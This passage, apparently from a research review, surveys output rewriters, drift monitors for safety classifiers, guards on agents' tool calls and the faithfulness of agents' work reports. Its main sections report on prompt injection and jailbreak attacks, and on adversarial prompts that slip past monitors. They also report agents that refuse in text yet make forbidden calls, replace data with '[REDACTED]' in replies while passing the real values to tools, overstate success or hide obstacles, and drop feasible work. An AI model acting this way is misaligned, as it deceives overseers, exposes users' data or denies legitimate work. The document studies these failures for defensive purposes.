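Tests of rewriters are much scarcer. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few, a competition in rewriting abusive posts politely. The organisers supplied 400 training examples in each of nine languages and none in six others: Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). They then tested the rewriters on 600 abusive sentences in each of the 15 languages and reported separate scores for the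 two groups.

Each rewrite's score was the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, measuring politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. A polite sentence that has lost its meaning scores close to zero, so a rewriter can't do well by deleting everything.

Dementieva and colleagues call one earlier rewriter's performance on the six new languages promising, although it was trained only on the other nine. But *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that automatic systems in the competition remained far below human rewriters, especially in languages with little training data, and that Tatar had the lowest scores. Some entrants gathered more data themselves. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a collection of about 18,000 pairs of abusive and polite sentences covering all 15 languages, so its results don't show how well a rewriter handles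 a language it wasn't trained on.

Poor detection can also limit editing. The organisers' simplest system in the competition deleted any word on a list of abusive terms, which had 141,000 entries for Russian but only 133 for Hindi. Even a perfect deletion step would therefore leave a lot of Hindi abuse in place. The damage done by editing can also be hard to measure. None of the language models that the organisers tried as judges of fluency agreed well with people, with correlations below 0.35.

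These rewriters edited short posts written by people, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewriting a model's drafts. There is little evidence on how well a rewriter of model drafts works with an unfamiliar field or set of rules, apart from Bei and colleagues' test of PolicyMem on policy sets it wasn't trained on.

Operators can also accidentally change what they block when they update a filter, because the new version may use different categories of harm. These categories changed between successive Llama Guard releases, so Shire and Kim left those releases out of their main comparisons.

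### Detecting drift while the system runs

People change how they phrase requests, and attackers invent new methods, so a filter can go out of date without any update. Labelled examples of the new traffic may take weeks to arrive. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that needs no labels. It compares a filter's latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from normal traffic, using

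$$D = \max_s \,\lvert F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{reference}}(s) \rvert$$

where *F*(*s*) is the share of scores at or below *s*. If *D* exceeds a limit, the monitor raises an alarm.

Leong tested four classifiers on streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With the shorter window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The delay depended on the classifier and the type of change. The monitor took 28 prompts to detect paraphrases with DeBERTa, a small classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma.

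Real drift would often be harder to detect, because these streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The monitor was detecting a new mix of traffic, which doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier had become less accurate. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, at least 20% of them had to change for the monitor to raise an alarm in 80% of runs. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a change in 4% of prompts after about 930 prompts, but Leong got conflicting results on how often it raises false alarms in mixed traffic.

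Ordinary variety in the traffic also triggered false alarms from the main monitor. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless traffic included creative writing, code and long conversations. Setting the monitor's threshold on a representative sample of that traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

The monitor is weakest against prompts that fool the classifier. In a small test, Leong used prompts that had already fooled DeBERTa. Most scored like harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier that the attacker hasn't targeted can help. Of 49 attack prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, 37 produced a suspicious disagreement between DeBERTa and Llama Guard 3. This protection weakens if the attacker can optimise against both classifiers at once.

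### A recovery step that often fails

After an alarm, Leong's system is meant to adapt the classifier's decisions to the new traffic. It uses conformal prediction, the approach behind Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for deleting doubtful claims. For each prompt, the system returns a set of plausible labels ("safe", "unsafe", both or neither) and makes a decision only if the set contains exactly one. The target for coverage, the share of sets that include the right label, is 90%.

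Coverage falls when new prompts differ from the old ones used to set the cut-off. The standard correction gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Here *p* is how common an example like *x* is in each kind of traffic. Leong estimated this ratio by training a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, and kept the weights between 0.1 and 10. The table shows coverage when the traffic changed to paraphrased harmful prompts.

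| Classifier | Before the change | After the change | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Reweighting helped DeBERTa but did almost nothing for the other three. Each prompt was represented by hundreds or thousands of numbers, and there were only a few hundred prompts, so the simple classifier could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It scored every old example as unlike the new traffic and gave them all the minimum weight. Equal weights leave the cut-off almost unchanged, and the system does not flag that the correction has failed.

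Compressing each representation to 32 numbers fixed much of this on a set of real jailbreak prompts, raising coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't test the fix on the other kinds of change. A set containing both labels always includes the right one, so a system can reach high coverage by rarely making a decision. Leong didn't measure how often the system returned both labels.

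### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Privacy rules may prevent an operator from reading conversations to check its filter's verdicts. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) used a second model to predict whether each verdict is right. They built their predictors from 12 of 13 sets of labelled examples and tested them on the remaining set, leaving out each set in turn. The sets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and instructions hidden in emails or documents.

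The filters, three open guard models, averaged 58% to 69% accuracy on this range of material and missed roughly half of what they should have flagged.

The best predictors used GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in the prompt. The table compares them with simply trusting every verdict.

| Guard model | Verdicts that were right | Correct predictions about the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
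| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

Each filter gives one of two verdicts, so predicting that it is wrong means giving the opposite verdict. Part of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better filter than the three it was checking. The gains were also uneven, and for Qwen3Guard even the most consistent GPT-5.4 method helped on only eight of the 13 sets.

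Smaller predictors also estimated the probability that each verdict was right. These estimates were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data, with an average gap of at least 20 points between confidence and accuracy, so an operator can't use them to estimate its filter's overall accuracy. They were better at ranking verdicts, and an operator that kept only the highest-ranked ones could hold errors to 10% while accepting 24% to 36% of the filter's decisions.

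Faulkner and colleagues suggest sending the rest to a stronger automated checker where privacy rules allow it. The operator still has to decide how far down the ranking to accept verdicts. The researchers could find the 10% point because their test sets had labels, but an operator who can't read its own traffic has no labels to use.

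## When a model uses tools, does correcting its text correct its actions?

Correcting an agent's text doesn't correct its actions. The written reply and the tool calls are separate outputs, and the calls have often taken effect before a rewriting layer receives the reply. The layer can still make the agent's report clearer and more accurate if it has a record of what the agent did.

### Two outputs in one response

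A model with tools can return text and a tool call in the same response. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which a text block holds the prose and a tool block holds a tool's name and the values to pass to it. If the tool block requests a transfer, an application that runs it without checking the text will make the transfer even if the text block reads "I can't make that transfer".

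The chance to check a tool call before it runs depends on who runs the tool. When the customer's application runs it, the application receives the request first and could inspect it. Other tools run on the provider's servers, and Anthropic says these have usually finished by the time the application sees the response. In both cases, the agent writes its final reply after its last call.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* lists separate controls for the final output, tool behaviour and human approval of sensitive actions. OpenAI says its agent software by default checks the user's request while the model is running, to save time, so the agent may already have used tools when the check rejects the request.

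The composition formula leads to the same conclusion. Let *u* be the draft text, *a* the tool calls that come with it, and *u′* the text after the layer has changed it. Then

$$P(u', a \mid x) = \sum_{u} P_{\text{upstream}}(u, a \mid x)\; P_{\text{layer}}(u' \mid x, u, a)$$

Summing this over every possible *u′* gives the probability of the calls *a*. The layer's factor sums to 1, so the probability is the same as it would be without the layer. Even a perfect rewriter therefore has no effect on these calls. It can affect later calls only if the agent reads the edited text before making them.

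### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often a model refuses a request in words but attempts the forbidden action. They tested six models that were current in February 2026, each working as an assistant in six regulated fields: drug safety, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure. The simulated tools returned invented records containing planted personal data.

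For each field, the researchers wrote seven requests for restricted data. Some were blunt, while others used role-play, a claim of authority or a fake emergency. They varied the wording of the requests, the instructions in the system prompt and the controls on tool calls, and ran each combination three times. They also included two legitimate requests per field for comparison. The experiment produced 17,420 usable results.

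Rules written in code decided whether a call was forbidden. In most fields, any call to a tool whose description mentioned sensitive data counted. Other software searched the final reply for phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot", and for the planted data. The two main scores are

$$\text{GAP} = \text{forbidden call} \wedge \text{refusal} \wedge \text{no personal data in the reply}$$

$$\text{LEAK} = \text{forbidden call} \wedge \text{personal data in the reply}$$

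The table shows results for the restricted requests. The neutral prompt contained no safety guidance. The safety prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and to explain its refusal instead of making an improper call.

| Model | Forbidden call, neutral prompt | Forbidden call, safety prompt | Refused but called, neutral prompt | Refused but called, safety prompt |
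|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 7% | 4% |

The safety prompt reduced the rate of forbidden calls for every model, by 15 to 42 percentage points. A prompt can do this because the model reads it before choosing an action. But in 219 runs, about 5% of those with that prompt, the model refused in its text and still made a forbidden call, and every model did this at least once. Claude's rates were low largely because it seldom used tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no calls in 74% of runs, and in 76% of the runs where it did make calls, at least one was forbidden.

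A written refusal is a better sign of safe behaviour in some models than in others. With the safety prompt, 1.0% of Claude's refusals and 31.3% of DeepSeek's came with a forbidden call. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they look, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply the model wrote after all its calls had finished. A model that fetched some records and then declined to pass them on because of what they contained would get the same score as one that was going to refuse from the start but made the call anyway. The query reaches the database in both cases, but only the second suggests a disconnect between refusing and acting.

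Other behaviour is harder to explain as the model changing its mind. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply in place of a social security number or password but passed the real one to a tool, so a filter on the reply would have found nothing to remove.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found more frequent contradictions in seven small open models. They gave each model a harmful request, a web address and a tool for fetching the page. The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their tool calls. The share ranged from zero for Mistral 7B, which rarely called the tool, to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo 12B.

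By contrast, Verma and colleagues found only one such case in 1,600 runs without safeguards, although 10.6% of the runs included an unsafe action. They suggest that newer models, different scenarios or their strict definition could explain the difference. Newer models can't fully explain it, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. The definition probably matters more. Verma and colleagues counted only refusals that accompanied the call, while Cartagena and Teixeira counted only those in the final reply, after the calls had finished. It is therefore uncertain how often agents refuse and act anyway, but all three studies found unsafe calls.

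An output filter can itself create this mismatch. With the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 leaked personal data in 46% of runs and refused while attempting a forbidden call in another 21%. A filter that replaced every reply containing personal data with a standard refusal would stop the leaks, but in 67% of runs the user would then see a refusal even though the agent had attempted a forbidden call. The agent would still attempt such a call in 69% of runs, so anyone who judged it by its replies would think it much safer than it was.

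### What blocking the calls achieved

Cartagena and Teixeira also ran each test under three conditions: no controls, a program that silently logged forbidden tool calls, and a program that blocked those calls and removed personal data from tool results. With the neutral prompt, the blocking program reduced the share of runs that leaked data by 6 percentage points for Claude and by up to 31 for the other models.

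The share of runs with a forbidden attempt didn't detectably fall. The largest difference for any model was 4.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. With about 252 runs in each group, the study could reliably detect only changes of at least 10 to 13 points, so a smaller deterrent effect is possible.

The design also gave the controls little chance to deter forbidden calls. A run counts as unsafe from the first forbidden attempt, but nothing reveals the controls to the model until they deny a call, so they can hardly affect its behavior before then. Measuring behavior after a denial would be a better test. In preliminary observations, some models stopped after a denial and others kept trying with different tools. In extreme cases, models reported that they had completed a task the controls had blocked.

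Controls on calls don't replace checks on text, because a model can do harm without using a tool. Nawal and colleagues split the chance of a harmful reply into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no call})$$

Mistral 7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, and every reply after a call was harmful. When it made no call, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time. Overall, about 67% of harmful requests got a harmful answer (0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645), and blocking every call would have lowered that rate by at most 8 percentage points. The tool in this study could only fetch pages, so the harm the researchers measured was in the text, where an output filter might have caught it. A tool that sends money, however, can do harm that never appears in the text.

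### Why a refusal may not carry over to a call

Safety training has mostly taught models what to write. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting refusals persist when the same model has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three. One version was an ordinary chat message, another asked the model to use a tool, and the last added pressure or a jailbreak. They used twenty coded rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as a request for private health data or a transfer without the required approval.

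Their main measure considers only requests that the model refused in chat:

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools}}{\text{refused in chat}}$$

This differs from the GAP score because the refusal and the tool call come from separate runs. In the run with tools, the model might not refuse at all.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence, ordinary tool request | Divergence, under pressure |
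|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but made unsafe calls for about 150 of those once it had tools. Llama refused equally often in chat but made unsafe calls for less than half as many of the requests it had refused, a difference that a chat test would have missed. Command R did best largely because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe.

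Gupta and colleagues also found models refusing a request in text while making the tool call for it in the same turn. In one example, a user asked Gemma to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma refused, citing privacy law, and asked for the patient's ID. In the same turn, it made a tool call for the record, including protected health data, of patient 12345, an ID the user had never given.

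To investigate the cause, the researchers looked for a refusal signal inside each model. They recorded its internal state *x* just before it began to answer, and averaged these states separately for harmful and benign chat requests. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and the signal measures how far a state lies along it:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}, \qquad s = \hat{r}^{\top} x$$

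In every model except Llama, the signal was weaker when the request involved tools. In all five models, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with ranking scores between 0.76 and 0.86.

The weaker signal accounts for only part of the unsafe calls. Resetting it to its level in the matching chat prompt prevented 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's and 34% of Command R's. It prevented 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made few to begin with. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call at all instead of a safe one, and at least 80% of the calls that each model still made were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

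In Mistral and Llama, increasing the signal further removed nearly all unsafe calls but also 87% to 90% of calls for benign requests. It is somewhat unclear what the signal represents, because deleting it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often. The tool and chat prompts were also worded differently, so tool access may not be the only reason for the gap.

Written refusals and tool calls are still linked in some models, according to Nawal and colleagues. They trained each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in any of the examples. In three of the models, the training reduced tool calls for new harmful requests and left tool use for harmless requests almost unchanged.

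| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before | After | Harmless requests that led to a call, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |

The other four results were less useful. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls but also fewer harmless ones. Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool entirely, and Qwen2.5 7B began repeating tool-call text. Each model was trained only once, and all used the same settings, so better settings might have helped.

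Training a model on refusals written by an output layer might therefore change its actions too, but the operator has to measure the model's tool calls to find out.

### What a rewriter can fix in an agent's report

A person who delegates a long task to an agent often reads only the final reply. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could understand these replies. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 480 replies while working on two research and two business projects for a scripted client.

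A reply failed if it was in the wrong language, didn't answer the request, or used an expression that the client couldn't interpret from the conversation and files they had seen. Gemini 3 Flash stood in for the client. It listed the questions a client would need answered to understand the reply, then had to find and quote the answers. Its verdicts agreed with the majority of five human annotators about as well as the individual annotators did.

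By this standard, 54% of the replies failed. Replies that followed at least three rounds of tool calls failed more often, at 70%. Many failures came from names the agent had picked up or invented while working. For example, one reply cited "R07", a paper's number in an index the client had never seen.

The researchers then had a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rewrite 256 replies. For each reply, they gave it the request, the draft and the work record, which includes the agent's tool calls and their results. They told it to answer the client's latest message first, explain what the agent did and found, define unfamiliar names, and use only facts from the record.

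| Version of the reply | Failure rate | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 1.41 |
| Agent told that the client hasn't seen its work | 0.50 | 1.34 |
| Agent told what the reply must contain | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| Rewritten by the second model | 0.36 | 1.13 |

Five human annotators, who didn't know which replies had been rewritten, confirmed the improvement. The share of failing verdicts was 0.52 for the original replies and 0.32 for the rewritten ones.

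The replies became both easier to use and more accurate, which is good evidence for rewriting. Much of the improvement probably came from the rewriter's access to the work record, since it can't explain "R07" unless it can look up the paper. But an operator who controls the agent's prompt can get part of the benefit without a second model. Adding the requirements to the prompt reduced errors and omissions slightly more than the rewriter did. The rewriter is most useful when the operator can't change the prompt or when the reply already exists.

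### When a clear report hides a bad action

A clear reply can still give a false account of the work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the task.

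In one session, an agent tried to fix a database with missing tables. It added code and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code relied on a routine that discarded every database command. A rewriter that saw only the report could have made the claim clearer without discovering that it was false.

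A false report doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. *MCAIR* (2026) defines false claims of completion as a mismatch between the report and the record, whatever the cause. But *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier tests in which agents hid obstacles and reported success after researchers made tasks impossible by breaking tools or removing files.

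Omissions are even more common. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Most of these omissions are ordinary summarising, since the typical session had 59 actions and few readers would want to read about each one. But a short report can easily leave out an action the reader would have objected to.

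Rewriting could make this worse if readers check well-written reports less often. Suppose 37 of 100 reports contain a false claim, and checking a report always reveals it. If readers check half the reports when the writing is awkward, they miss 18 or 19 false ones. If they check only a fifth when the writing is polished, they miss about 30. The rewriter would have to correct more than a third of the false reports to make up for the lost checking. These checking rates are invented, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether rewriting changes how often people check.

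Automated reviewers may have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models judging agents could rely on cues such as a confident closing sentence. A reviewer that reads only the rewritten report may therefore approve work that failed.

The unusable-replies study measures only part of this risk. Jiang and colleagues had a checking model compare each reply with the work record and list factual errors, omissions and "downplayed" problems (failures or caveats that the reply hid or softened). Their published count includes only errors and omissions, so a rewrite could score better while making bad news sound milder. The rewriter also wasn't told to point out actions the agent had no permission to take.

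Comparing the report with the record is a more direct safeguard. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that extracts each claim about the work and looks for supporting evidence in the record. On 419 reports, its F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. An operator that uses both a rewriter and a detector should run the detector last, because rewritten replies in Jiang and colleagues' study still averaged about one error for every two.

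This kind of detector checks what the report claims, so it may miss an action that the report never mentions. For actions such as payments, deletions and access changes, ordinary software can add a list taken straight from the tool log, which the rewriter can't alter. At the bank, such a list would show the £20 credit even if the rewriter had deleted the sentence about a refund. The customer and the bank's staff would then know about the mistake, but reversing it would take another transaction.

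## Can a layer repair an agent's actions before they are carried out?

A layer can repair an agent's actions if it checks each tool call before the call runs. In tests, such layers stop most attacks that would otherwise succeed, and agents usually finish more legitimate work when the layer returns an explanation of the problem than when it ends the task. The protection depends on how accurately the layer assesses each call and on whether every call passes through it.

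### From a proposed call to an executed one

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and can send them back for revision. The agent writes a short plan and proposes a call. The system holds the call while a guard model, Tri-Guard, reads the user's task, the history, the plan, the call and the list of available tools. Tri-Guard then returns written feedback and one of three decisions. If the decision is "proceed", the system runs the call. If it is "refuse", the agent writes a refusal and the task ends. If it is "update", the system adds the feedback to the agent's context, and the agent proposes another call, which Tri-Guard checks in the same way. After three "update" decisions in a row, the system ends the task without running anything. It rarely reaches that limit,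 because a single revision settled 93.4% of the cases where Tri-Guard asked for a change.

In the bank example, the assistant proposes a £20 credit based on a mistaken transfer fee of £25. A guard with access to the fee schedule can hold the credit and return the correct fee of £45, which means there is nothing to refund. The assistant can then answer the customer correctly without issuing the credit.

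### Why a call is harder to edit than a sentence

If a filter replaces a customer's name with a placeholder, the sentence is still readable, but a payment to a placeholder account fails. Even small errors in an action matter. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a date as mm/dd/yyyy when the tool expects mm-dd-yyyy.

A call can be well-formed and still be wrong. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service requests while a guard checked each call against written rules. Of the 1,702 calls the guard stopped, 572 were unauthorized, usually because the customer hadn't confirmed the change or didn't own the record. Another 411 came too early, for example before the agent had verified the customer's identity.

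Editing a call's arguments can't supply a missing confirmation. Only 252 of 1,613 rule violations came from an argument's value, and an automatic search found a permitted version of 88 of those calls, mostly by sending a refund to the original payment method. Editing the call could therefore repair about one in 18 violations. An edited call may also need fresh approval. Sankar and colleagues tie each customer confirmation to the exact arguments, so consent to one payment can't authorise another.

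A text layer can hold back a sentence until the whole answer is ready, but a guard has to decide on a payment before the agent has taken its later steps. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a guard that never interferes with permitted behaviour can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an identifiable step and the guard can recognise that step from the history. "Send nothing after the user revokes access" meets this condition. "A confirmation must eventually follow every payment" doesn't, because no single step breaks it, and the payment has already been made by the time it is clear that no confirmation will come.

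Harm can also build up from steps that each look harmless. Suppose the bank limits credits to £50 per customer per day, and the assistant issues three credits of £20. The calls are identical, so a guard that judges each one alone has no reason to treat the third differently. Ray's solution is to keep a running total. With *s* for the amount already sent to a recipient that day, *v* for the proposed amount and *c* for the limit, the guard allows the call only if

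$$s + v \leq c$$

The first two credits pass, but the third is blocked because it would bring the recipient's total to £60. An agent could still split a large sum among many recipients, so the bank would also need to limit the total across all recipients.

The payment total has to come from the bank's records, not from the agent's report of what it has done, and has to include payments whose outcome is unknown. Sankar and colleagues' system records each permitted call before the tool runs, so a lost reply can't lead the agent to make a one-time payment twice.

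### Stopping the task or explaining the problem

Giving the agent another attempt has a cost, because each new proposal is another chance for the guard to miss something. Let *q* be the chance that the first proposal is unsafe and *q′* the chance that the second is. Let *m* be the guard's miss rate, *f* its false-block rate, and *b* the share of first proposals that it blocks. Then

$$P(\text{unsafe call runs}) = qm + b\,q'm$$

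$$P(\text{safe call runs}) = (1-q)(1-f) + b\,(1-q')(1-f)$$

The first term in each line is the result when a block ends the task, and the second is what one retry adds.

Suppose 30% of an agent's first proposals are unsafe, and the guard misses 5% of unsafe calls and blocks 5% of safe ones. It then blocks 32% of first proposals. If a block ends the task, an unsafe call runs in 1.5% of tasks and a safe call in 66.5%. If the agent gets one retry after a block, and feedback cuts the unsafe share of retries to 10%, an unsafe call runs in 1.7% of tasks and a safe call in 93.9%. But if all the retries were unsafe, allowing them would roughly double the rate of unsafe calls to 3.1% and add no safe ones.

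Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) report results in *ToolSafe* that resemble the favourable case. They trained a guard model, TS-Guard, to judge whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed tool call follows from an attack, and whether the call is safe. They used it in two systems, one that ends the task when it detects a problem and one that returns TS-Guard's analysis to the agent. The tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to text the agent reads, either in the user's request (direct injection) or in a tool's output (indirect injection).

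| Agent and test | Attacks that succeeded, task ended | Attacks that succeeded, feedback | Tasks completed, task ended | Tasks completed, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 1.0% | 1.2% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o, ASB direct | 5.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o, ASB indirect | 5.5% | 6.2% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 1.1% | 1.8% | 36.5% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB direct | 5.8% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 30.0% |
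| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB indirect | 6.5% | 7.0% | 50.0% | 58.1% |

In all six comparisons, feedback led to more completed tasks but let slightly more attacks through. Without any guard, attacks succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time, so the added risk is small compared with the protection. The comparison is imperfect because the system that ended tasks also ran a separate input filter, which may have stopped some legitimate work. Both agents are also old models.

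The content of the feedback affects how well it works. In the indirect test, giving Qwen2.5-14B the full analysis instead of only a safety rating cut the attack success rate from 26.0% to 7.0% and raised task completion from 52.5% to 58.1%.

### Training a guard to ask for changes

A loop that allows revision helps little if the guard rarely triggers a revision. When Sun and colleagues put TS-Guard into TRIAD with Qwen3-32B as the agent, the agent refused in 89% of direct attacks and 95% of indirect ones, but completed only about 1% of the legitimate tasks.

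Tri-Guard was trained on 5,288 recorded runs to avoid this. It learned to answer "proceed" for harmless plans, "refuse" for harmful requests, and "update" when an attack had contaminated a legitimate task. GPT-5.4 wrote the example feedback. The table compares Tri-Guard with the same 9-billion-parameter model before this training, with results averaged over four agents, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

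| Guard | Direct attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 15.4% | 69.0% | 41.5% |
| Untrained model | 5.6% | 26.3% | 5.4% | 26.5% |
| Tri-Guard | 13.0% | 64.5% | 7.8% | 72.7% |

Training more than doubled both the number of completed tasks and the success rate of direct attacks. A bank might prefer the untrained model for payments and Tri-Guard for tasks where a mistake is easy to undo.

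The two research teams report different results for ToolSafe. Mou and colleagues found that agents using it completed 49% to 58% of tasks under indirect attack, while Sun and colleagues measured 10% to 16%. Sun and colleagues used different agents and changed some of the benchmark's settings, and each team's own system scored highest in its own test. An operator can't assume that either result will hold for its own agent.

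### Guards that block too much or too little

Guards with similar aims can make opposite mistakes. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often several guards correctly judged safe and unsafe actions.

| Guard | Safe actions judged correctly | Unsafe actions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 4B | 26.5% | 98.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 42.3% | 96.4% |
| TS-Guard | 94.4% | 74.7% |
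| Qwen3 4B, no guard training | 98.9% | 22.2% |

Each guard also changed its verdict more often on the kind of action it judged less accurately, which was safe actions for AgentDoG and unsafe actions for TS-Guard.

StepGuard's training tackles the imbalance in two ways. Its examples include pairs of runs that share the same history and differ only from the risky step onwards, along with harmless uses of the same tools. A guard can't learn from these to treat a payment tool as dangerous in itself. Training also gives more weight to whichever kind of action the guard currently judges worse. Leaving aside some limits on its size, the weight is

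$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(-\Delta, 0), \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(\Delta, 0)$$

where Δ is accuracy on safe actions minus accuracy on unsafe ones, and *λ* sets the strength of the correction. Compared with the same training without these weights, agents completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks instead of 85.3%, and 66.7% instead of 60.0% on a second benchmark, AgentDyn. Attacks succeeded only 0.3 points more often on each.

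StepGuard cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 25.1% to 1.2% without reducing the share of tasks completed. On AgentDyn, it cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 9.3%, but task completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. Task completion fell most on AgentHarm, which tests agents on openly harmful requests and similar harmless ones. The agent's score for harmful actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks it completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. Each check took about 0.6 seconds.

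Small error rates add up over a long task. If a guard wrongly blocks 2% of safe calls and a task needs 20 such calls, about a third of tasks will have at least one false block (1 − 0.98²⁰). Those tasks fail if a block ends them, but the agent may recover if the guard returns feedback instead.

### When the agent gives up

Warnings can also make an agent abandon work it could have done. Dai and Wang (2027), in *AGENTGUARD*, studied a milder intervention that adds relevant rules to the agent's context before it acts, without intercepting its calls. They derived 15 rules, such as not weakening a test to make it pass, from 461 recorded failures of coding agents.

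The rules were tested with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 programming tasks, three times each. Every task contained one troublesome step, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, among legitimate ones. With the rules, the share of runs with improper actions fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that succeeded in every respect rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent refused or dropped feasible work in 19.3% of runs, which it had never done without the rules. It completed all the legitimate work in 42% of runs, down from 49%, although that difference could be due to chance. The reviewers could also tell which runs had used the rules, which might have influenced their judgments.

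Much of the lost work was avoidable. Of 129 runs in which the rules prevented an improper action, 100 lost no legitimate work. Feedback should therefore specify which parts of the task the agent can still do, as well as what it must not do.

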